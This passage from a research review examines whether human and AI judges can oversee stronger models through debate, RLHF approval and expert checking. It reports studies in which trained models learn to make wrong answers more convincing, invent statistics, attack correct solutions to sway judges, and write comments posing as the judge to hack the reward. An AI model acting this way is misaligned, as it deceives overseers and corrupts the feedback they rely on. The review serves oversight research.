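Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text in five experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it dealt only with exploratory research. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic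 aircraft had never existed.

Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In a separate experiment, participants questioned a single consultant, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is far from reliable when tossing a coin would give 50%. The gain was also large partly because accuracy started so low. If participants had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second choice, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine percentage points on average. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterward. In a group that small, guessing could easily produce 53 right answers.

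The other experiments add evidence that debate helped, but not that it helped much. In one, participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic, and 58.4% were right. In another, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after participants read the debate, and was almost unchanged, at 62.2%, after they discussed the question in small groups. In the last, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate, then to 57.1% after participants discussed the question with two AI models.

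Pooling people's judgments without discussion worked better. Carro and colleagues used their existing data to calculate how groups would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterward. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%.

More confident judgments were more likely to be right. Participants who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with about 61% for everyone. But only about 28% of judgments were that confident. If an organisation accepted those and sent the rest to an expert, the expert would have to handle nearly three quarters of the questions, and one in four of the accepted judgments would still be wrong.

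Participants would have done far better by asking a model directly than by reading a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Carro and colleagues also gave the questions to several commercial models, most or all of them weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tests. These models were right about 85% to 93% of the time without reading a debate or being told what to believe. The facts were probably in their training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about questions whose answers nobody has published. But it is a fair comparison for a student or a rater, who has such a model at hand.

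### When debate helps a weaker judge

Companies would like AI systems to do much of this judging, since people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

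The most accurate judges had little room to improve through debate. To test whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs about each topic. GPT-4o then improved by about 7 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10, while other models hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its false belief may just be following its instructions.

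Having AI judges confer could make them less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When they did not have to agree, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed. Conferring helped panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but not panels of seven copies of the same model.

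Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about AI judges. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of their human participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about Covid-19, and asked it to judge as those people would. When the debaters also had the descriptions, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Without the descriptions, GPT-4o did about as well as the people.

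Differences in ability between debater and judge may explain some of these mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate did not help on coding and logic tasks where the debaters had no such advantage. This makes sense, because a debater who cannot recognise an error cannot point it out to the judge.

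Too large a gap may also be a problem. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the debaters know noticeably more than the judge but the judge can still follow their arguments. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiments benefited from debate although they probably knew far less than the debaters. However, the debates were short, and the questions required unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

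Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the abilities of judges and debaters affect judges' success in debates about factual knowledge and reading comprehension. According to Recchia and colleagues, more capable judges reached the right verdict more often, while making the debaters more capable made no difference, even though it widened the gap between them and the judge. That would be good news for human judges, whose abilities change slowly while AI systems improve.

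But the difficulty of the questions stayed the same. Recchia and colleagues point out that more capable judges may have known more of the answers already, without being better at evaluating the debate. In practice, people will use stronger models for harder questions. To test whether debate would still work then, researchers would have to make the questions harder as the debaters improve, while keeping the judges the same.

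### Accuracy with and without help

The table compares the experiments with human judges. In the experiments by Rahman and Carro and their colleagues, the AI systems defended right and wrong answers about equally often. A judge who always agreed with the consultant, or always chose the same debater, would therefore be right about 50% of the time. Users who ask a model for its own answer would usually do better than that.

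| Study | Judges | Task | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Deference baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 4 people | Exam questions with a chatbot | 57% | 75% | 57% (66% with better prompting) |
| Bowman and colleagues | 4 people | Questions about unread stories with a chatbot | 49% | 77% | 59% (67% with better prompting) |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 people | Law, medicine and Lojban, questioning GPT-3.5 | 55% | 71% | 75% |
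| Recchia and colleagues | 106 people | Law, surgery and Lojban, researching GPT-4's answers | 73% (10 other people, with web search) | 73–74% | 75% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People with mainstream or sceptical views | Covid-19 claims, debate | 63% | 70% | About 50% by design |
| Rahman and colleagues | People with mainstream or sceptical views | Covid-19 claims, consultancy | 61% | 60% | About 50% by design |
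| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts | Unfamiliar science, debate | 41% | 58% | 50% by design |
| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts | Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 51% | 49% | 50% by design |
| Carro and colleagues | Groups of non-experts | Unfamiliar science, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% | 50% by design |

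## What happens when a model is trained on judgments by people who cannot check its work?

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the harm may be limited to that answer. But if a company trains a model on the judgment, the mistake also affects what the model tells other people.

### How approval becomes reward

In a simple form of RLHF, an answer gets a reward of 1 if the judge approves it and 0 if not. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that get above-average rewards. How strongly this pushes the model towards right answers depends on the *approval gap*, the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones.

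The engineering students who checked physics solutions approved 78.9% of the right ones and 7.9% of the wrong ones, an approval gap of 0.71. The statistics learners reported about 15% of their chatbot's errors. If an unreported error counts as approved, they approved about 85% of the wrong answers, so their gap would be about 0.15 if they approved every right answer and smaller if they didn't.

If a model is right with probability *a*, its average reward is

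(approval rate for wrong answers) + *a* × (approval gap).

The worse judges are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the more a model gains from being persuasive compared with being accurate. Suppose the model is right half the time. If it made its wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approved 10 percentage points more of them, its average reward would rise by 0.05 with either group. To gain as much from accuracy, it would have to get 7 percentage points more answers right with the engineering students as judges, but 33 points more with the statistics learners.

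A small approval gap does not have to ruin training if judges' mistakes are random, because random mistakes average out over many judgments. But judges approve some kinds of wrong answer much more often than others.

### Why errors become more convincing

Suppose a company asks a model many hard questions, keeps the answers that judges approve, and trains the model to give each kind of answer as often as that kind appears among the approved answers.

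| Kind of answer | Share before training | Approved by judges | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 80% | 36% |
| Obvious error | 40% | 10% | 9% |
| Convincing error | 40% | 60% | 55% |

The model's accuracy nearly doubles. But the judges now approve 53% of its wrong answers, up from 35% before training, because most of the obvious errors have disappeared. Their approval gap has fallen from 0.45 to 0.27, although they judge each kind of answer exactly as well as before.

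With more rounds of training, right answers would eventually replace wrong ones, because judges approve right answers most often. But on questions the model cannot answer, there are no right answers to reward, so each round only makes its errors more convincing.

### A test with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens to people. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the story answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.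 Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

The reward used in training came from automatic stand-ins for human judgment, and the human evaluators judged only the results. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

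| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers overall, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. The false acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they did not rise because the model got different questions wrong. People also checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

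Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so people had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's errors misled people far less often.

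### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the model had been given only the opening of each story. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could hardly identify correct answers.

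They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but this time gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but again left text out of the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This is a serious objection to the finding that training left accuracy unchanged. Its implications for false acceptance are less clear, because Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing, as in the worked example above. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to show people the corrected model's wrong answers from before and after training.

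The programming result may also be sounder than the others. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect, according to *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong.

That version also includes a reply from the original team, which argues that many companies cut off long texts in training. The team also says it withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some force, since a judge who cannot check an answer is in much the same position. But most non-experts can recognise at least some right answers, so the story experiments are best seen as an extreme case in which the approval gap was probably close to zero.

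Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is when companies train on paid raters' judgments.

Developers may miss such a problem if they rely on the raters or the reward scores to reveal it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. Wu also corrupted preference labels given to a reward model. When half the labels were corrupted, picking the answer with the highest reward was no better than picking at random, yet the chosen answers' scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. The highest score in a larger set tends to be higher even if the scores are unrelated to quality.

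### The same measurement with AI judges

An AI judge can assess thousands of answers, which makes it easier to measure the approval gap before and after training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B answer school maths questions and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training favoured the answers the model accepted. It approved 72% of its answers before training and 94% afterwards, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

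Zhou also showed the answers to other models that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Approval gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65%, 91% | 0.31, 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48%, 57% | 0.27, 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76%, 92% | 0.21, 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57%, 77% | 0.38, 0.17 |
| Three model families, all must approve | 44%, 55% | 0.31, 0.09 |

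Models from other companies and a larger model of the same family also missed the new errors, so the errors depended on weaknesses that the judges shared. Requiring three judges to agree therefore gave little protection.

Zhou had kept the model from reasoning at length so that it would make many mistakes. When the model could reason before answering, it was right about 84% of the time, and after training, the judge overestimated its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points. An accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that training could make convincing. This suggests that the danger is greatest on questions near the limit of a model's ability, where people are also least likely to know the answer.

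When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown, it approved about 1% of the wrong answers instead of 72%. Training the model with these assessments as the reward also kept its errors from becoming convincing. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself, which a non-expert could not do.

### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A model does not have to copy its supervisor's mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models could outperform their supervisors. They called this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. The weaker models stood in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

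Whether training on such judgments works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor labels 80% of examples correctly. If the mistakes are random, a model that learns the true rule will agree with 80% of the labels, and no other general rule will agree with more. A strong model may already know something close to the true rule, in which case training only has to get the model to use it. But if all the mistakes concern one recognisable kind of example, a model can agree with every label by learning the mistakes too, and a stronger model may be better at learning them.

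Two supervisors can be equally accurate but produce very different models. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that the best supervisor depends on which errors the strong model inherits, so a company cannot choose the best one by accuracy alone.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how spurious correlations, a common source of systematic error, affect a strong model trained on a weak model's labels. For example, most photos of cows show pastures and most photos of camels show deserts, so a weak model may partly rely on the background to tell the animals apart. In their mathematical model, a strong model trained on enough of the weak model's labels always does better than the weak model if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data. If unusual backgrounds are more common in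 one model's data, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the strong model may do no better even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image collections supported this. Retraining the strong model on the examples it was most confident about recovered some of the lost gain.

People's trust in fluent, confident answers may be similar to the weak model's use of backgrounds, because people may keep relying on fluency after training has made wrong answers fluent too.

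Some researchers try to use weak judgments more selectively. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to estimate which of a weak supervisor's labels are correct, and relies on those. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how strict its evaluator is, then tells the model during use to expect a strict one. In one experiment, this reduced how often the model wrongly agreed from 47.9% to 21.6% on average. But the method worked in only six of nine training runs. In the other three, the model kept its original tendency to agree.

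### Rewarding the winner of a debate

Debate could improve the reward by giving the judge a reason to reject convincing errors. Carro and colleagues found some evidence for this with human judges. After a debate, participants chose the true statement 57.6% of the time and the false one 42.4%, an approval gap of 0.15. When participants questioned a single consultant instead, a setup the researchers used to imitate ordinary RLHF, the gap was about zero. However, nobody had trained these debaters to persuade their judges, and such training might eliminate the gap.

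The experiments that use debate as a training signal have AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured whether debate produces better labels, without training a model on them. The judge read a solution to a coding or logic problem, with or without objections from a critic. In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed false rejection, so the gap between approval rates for correct and incorrect solutions widened by about as much. A single critique produced nearly all of this improvement. In the other two pairings, judges tended to repeat the critic's view without checking it, and debate did not help.

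In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 answers to each coding question and kept the one most likely to persuade a judge. Without a critic, answers selected this way persuaded the judge more often but were less accurate. With a critic, the selection did not reduce accuracy. The experiment covered only 10 questions.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to solve competition maths problems and another to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The solver became more accurate, and with the weaker judge it improved more than a solver trained without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in emotional language. In the longer debates, it first called a solution correct,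 then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The solver may have kept improving because right solutions were still more likely to be approved than wrong ones. A low approval rate does not stop a model from learning as long as this difference remains. Each setup had only one training run, so the results may not be typical.

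Debate also protected the judge from reward hacking in the larger experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward without doing the task better. The researchers trained one of Google's Gemini models on difficult maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the solver learned to write comments as if it were the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer included such comments. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

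The model's highest accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The difference between the first two is small. It matters more that accuracy lasted as training continued, because a company without an answer key cannot tell when to stop.

The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because, without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Even with the limit, a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

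They also asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, which is how companies often collect human preferences. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster than it learned to exploit a judge that saw a single solution.

### Asking experts only what is wrong

A specialist who cannot find the right answer may still know that one of the options is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but sure that the problem is not heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgments to evaluate and train AI systems.

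Suppose a question has four possible diagnoses, each from a different field. The researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask only whether the diagnosis from that specialist's field is correct. If the specialist says no, they check whether the AI system chose the rejected diagnosis. A right answer always avoids it, while a wrong answer avoids it two thirds of the time, because the rejected diagnosis is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. With *K* options, if the system avoids the rejected option in a share *q* of cases, its estimated accuracy is

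(*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2).

For example, if the system avoids the rejected diagnosis 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Rejections carry less information than full answers, so at this accuracy it takes about 386 rejections to match the precision of an estimate from 100 full answers.

If any answer other than the rejected option counts as approved, then with four options correct answers are always approved and wrong ones are approved two-thirds of the time, a gap of about 0.33. With ten options the gap is only 0.11, which is smaller than the largest gap the statistics learners could have achieved. But chance decides which wrong option the specialist rules out, so making a wrong answer more convincing doesn't make it more likely to be approved. Yin and colleagues also used their accuracy estimate to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and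 the chosen designs performed better.

The method needs specialists who are reliable within their own fields, and questions with a fixed list of options that divide neatly between those fields. A long proof or a research plan has no such list. A mistake may also lie in how the fields fit together, so that each specialist finds nothing wrong.

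## How far does evidence from students apply to overseers of AI?

Students usually work alone with a chatbot, want to finish an assignment or learn a topic, and can check answers only against what they know. A company could select and train overseers, pay them to look for errors and give them a protocol such as debate, which should help them catch more errors than students do. But it would also ask them to judge a stronger model, whose errors may be rarer and more convincing, and this should make them catch fewer.

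### When finding errors is the job

An overseer's only task is to look for errors, which a student working through practice problems has little reason to do. But people who are asked to look for errors can still miss them. When Talkington and Molzahn asked 30 power engineering students to find the three errors in ChatGPT's solution, 11 found all three and 7 found none.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but none of these checks could have revealed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the results. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between whether a warning sign is available and whether the overseer notices it. In the coding study, the sign did not exist until someone ran the right test,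 and even a diligent overseer needs knowledge to choose that test.

People who do have the knowledge may redo the AI system's work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 experienced graders from computer science and psychology. The graders had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the system's. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything", one complained. Several felt frustrated, bored or useless.

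The graders then thought of better approaches, such as checking only the answers with zero or full marks, or those where a harsh mark would make a student fail. Two groups designed screens that had only a button to finish the task and did not ask for a decision on every answer, so that users would not go back to grading. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many marking errors the graders caught, so the workshops show how people approach oversight but not how well they do it. Regrading is also the one method that non-experts cannot use.

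Money may not make much difference either. In *Confirmation bias*, half of the people who questioned GPT-3.5 knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but this had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they followed the model. It was a weak test, though, because the bonus, which nobody earned, depended on whether GPT-3.5 did better on other questions when it imitated the participant's way of questioning. A professional who might lose a job over a missed error has a stronger incentive, but may have less time than a student, who can take all evening. Google's raters had 15 minutes for a long answer.

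### Working with a system that is usually right

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Recchia's team cited, provides the broadest evidence on people in this role. In more than 95% of the arrangements it covers, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, much as an overseer does. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI system alone when the system was better than the person, but 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better.

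One experiment in the collection shows this by comparing two tasks that used the same interface and equally accurate AI. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI system with 73%, and together they reached 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI system again 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system. If so, the people who most need an AI system's help are also the least able to oversee it, because they are worse at judging when it is right.

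Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for and analyse experiments on generative AI. The agents found 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI system alone. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. A protocol like debate divides the work this way, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

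Another way to divide the work is to let an AI system decide the cases where it has high confidence and send people the rest. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which the AI system had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrong. Seeing its top two answers made people more accurate on the questions it had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the others. People who saw the system's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

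### Rarer errors and newer models

In several of the student experiments, half of the answers were wrong, which made errors easier to catch than they would be in practice. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which undergraduates classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, as happens when the typical voter is usually wrong.

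The students were labelling images rather than checking AI answers, so the figure may not apply to overseers. The cause probably still applies, because people who expect few errors need stronger evidence before they report one. They may also rely on the system more. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw an AI system get 10%, 30% or 50% of its tasks wrong, and those who saw fewer errors used it more.

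Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a commercial labelling platform where 20% of the images showed cancerous cells. Workers regularly received practice images with feedback, and when half of these showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the real images. A company could do the same by planting extra errors among the answers its overseers check. This would mainly make overseers more willing to reject answers, so they would probably reject more correct ones too.

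The student experiments also used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on the same questions, and the mistakes that remain can be harder to spot. The power engineering students, for example, had more trouble with o1's errors than an earlier class had with GPT-4's. For both reasons, today's overseers will probably catch a smaller share of errors than the students did.

### Do experts escape the problem?

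A company could choose overseers who know the subject. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected correct and flawed solutions in several fields and measured how well experts could tell them apart. In law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, the experts judged single sentences.

| Judges and material | Flawed material rejected | Right material rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
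| One clinician, answers to hard medical questions | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Three clinicians voting, sentences about surgery | 90% | 9% | 2.6 |
| One lawyer, sentences about law | 82% | 4% | 2.7 |
| One Lojban expert, sentences about Lojban | 87% | 1% | 3.4 |
| One programmer, whole programs | 98% | 1% | 4.4 |

Sensitivity is higher than the engineering students' 2.2 in every row except the first. The single-sentence figures are somewhat inflated because Recchia and colleagues left out sentences on which their reviewers had disagreed. The programmers' result is impressive because GPT-4 had missed the bug in the flawed programs. The programmers could write test cases, which gave them evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

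The clinicians did much worse, although they could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Almost all of the models that Recchia and colleagues tested, none newer than early 2025, did better than the clinicians. The researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and the clinicians picked the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time, so qualified doctors were non-experts on these questions. But every model did clearly worse than the Lojban expert.

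The clinicians also found it hard to use the base rate. After 149 questions, the researchers told them that GPT-4 had got only 20% of the questions right. The one clinician who answered every question chose the same answer as GPT-4 69% of the time before this and 58% afterwards. The other clinicians agreed with it 54% of the time both before and after. On the questions used for the comparison with models, a judge who rejected every answer would have been right 72% of the time, while the clinician was right 58% of the time.

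Even experts can disagree about which answer is better when there is no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterward, about as often as expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after a discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

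Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time, but they often had to compare scores from two different people because nobody else had rated both proposals. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

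The researchers therefore still predicted one another's preferences better than the models did. But 77% is a rate of agreement on the clearest cases, and nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. Strong confidence did help identify the judgments other experts would share, so experts may be better than most chatbot users at knowing which judgments to pass on.

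Clear written standards may also help. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, gave screened experts shared rules for rating the sources and neutrality of AI news answers. Agreement was between 0.69 and 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of these researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such rating systems. Experts who follow the same rules can also agree and still be wrong. The paper cites Kahneman and Klein's conclusion that expert intuition is reliable where a subject has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Programmers get feedback within seconds, while someone who chooses between research proposals may wait years for it and never learn how the rejected one would have turned out.

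### A system that argues better than people do

The errors in most student experiments were accidental or planted by researchers, but overseers may have to judge a system that has learned to win approval. Current models are already very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The debaters did not become significantly more persuasive after eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI.

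The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

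These people gave opinions and were not asked to check anything, so overseers might do better. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 within 5 to 10 months, but that would not help an overseer who has already approved an answer. Knowledge of the issue gave some protection, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. Limiting the length of arguments may also protect judges, as it did in Kenton's debate training.

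### Which way each difference points

The last column compares overseers with the students in experiments, on the assumption that everything else stays the same.

| Difference | Evidence | Overseers should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for errors is the goal | 23 of Talkington and Molzahn's 30 students found at least one error when asked to, but only 11 found all three | More, if they know enough to recognise an error |
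| Incentives and time | A bonus had no significant effect in *Confirmation bias*, and paid raters may have only 15 minutes | Unclear |
| Selection and training | Most experts in Recchia and colleagues' tests caught over 80% of flaws, but a clinician facing hard questions caught 44% | More, within their field |
| Errors are rarer | Epping and colleagues' students missed 51% of cancerous cells when 10% were cancerous | Fewer |
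| Models are newer | Students found o1's errors harder to spot than GPT-4's | Fewer |
| Training has shaped the errors | People approved 65% of wrong story answers after training and 41% before it, in Wen and colleagues' experiment | Fewer |
| A protocol structures the task | Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58% in Carro and colleagues' experiment | More, by a modest amount |
| Several people judge | Weighted votes reached 65% in the same debates, but voting increased the misses in Epping and colleagues' data | More, unless most judges share the error |

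The differences between students and overseers do not cancel out, because a company can choose its judges, protocol and team sizes but has much less control over how rare or convincing a model's errors are. Both problems will probably become harder to deal with as models improve.

### Should the student results carry over?

The best argument for applying the student findings to overseers is that someone who does not know enough to recognise an error will miss it whether the task is homework or oversight. Evidence from people placed in an oversight role fits this. Those who questioned GPT-3.5 knew that it was sometimes wrong and had advice on how to question it, yet they told right answers from wrong ones about as well as Estonian school students did with maths puzzles. Even doctors missed most of the flaws once the questions became hard enough. The student experiments mostly used frequent,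 accidental errors by older models, so they may overstate how well an unaided non-expert would do today.

The best argument against applying the student evidence to overseers is that organisations can set up oversight differently from the way students use chatbots. A student who accepts a wrong answer may have been trying only to finish the problem, so a low reporting rate does not measure how many errors that student could catch when trying to. Organisations can also change what the judge needs to know, for example by having programmers run tests instead of reading code. The student results range from 15% to 92% of errors caught, so there is no single rate to apply to overseers. Experiments on oversight may not be a good guide to practice either. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures,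 and researchers are only beginning to observe how people oversee AI systems in their work.

The first argument is more convincing when one person reads an answer and approves or rejects it. Much human feedback is collected this way today. The second is more convincing for designed protocols. For these, the student results show which weaknesses the design has to overcome, but not how often it will fail. The learning losses are harder to apply to overseers, because they were found mostly in people still learning a skill, and the evidence on experienced doctors is mixed.

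### An experiment that could decide

The two arguments lead to different predictions about what happens when the same person switches from learning to overseeing. Existing results cannot show which prediction is right, because students and overseers have faced different questions, errors and base rates. A direct test would keep all of these the same and change only whether people are learning or overseeing.

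Researchers could recruit 400 people who are new to statistics and use a short test to exclude anyone who can already solve the problems. Everyone would read the same 40 chatbot answers, 4 of them wrong, with the same textbook, time limit and pay. Half would start with a learning task, in which they would use the answers to solve practice problems and could press a button to report any answer that looked wrong. The other half would start with an oversight task, in which they would decide whether each answer was fit to show other students and could press the same button to reject it. Each person would later do the other task with new questions, but the main comparison would use only each person's first task, because people who have just been overseers may stay suspicious.

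Comparing the two tasks only by the share of errors caught would be misleading. Suppose people in the learning task report 15% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.3. The oversight task could have two quite different results.

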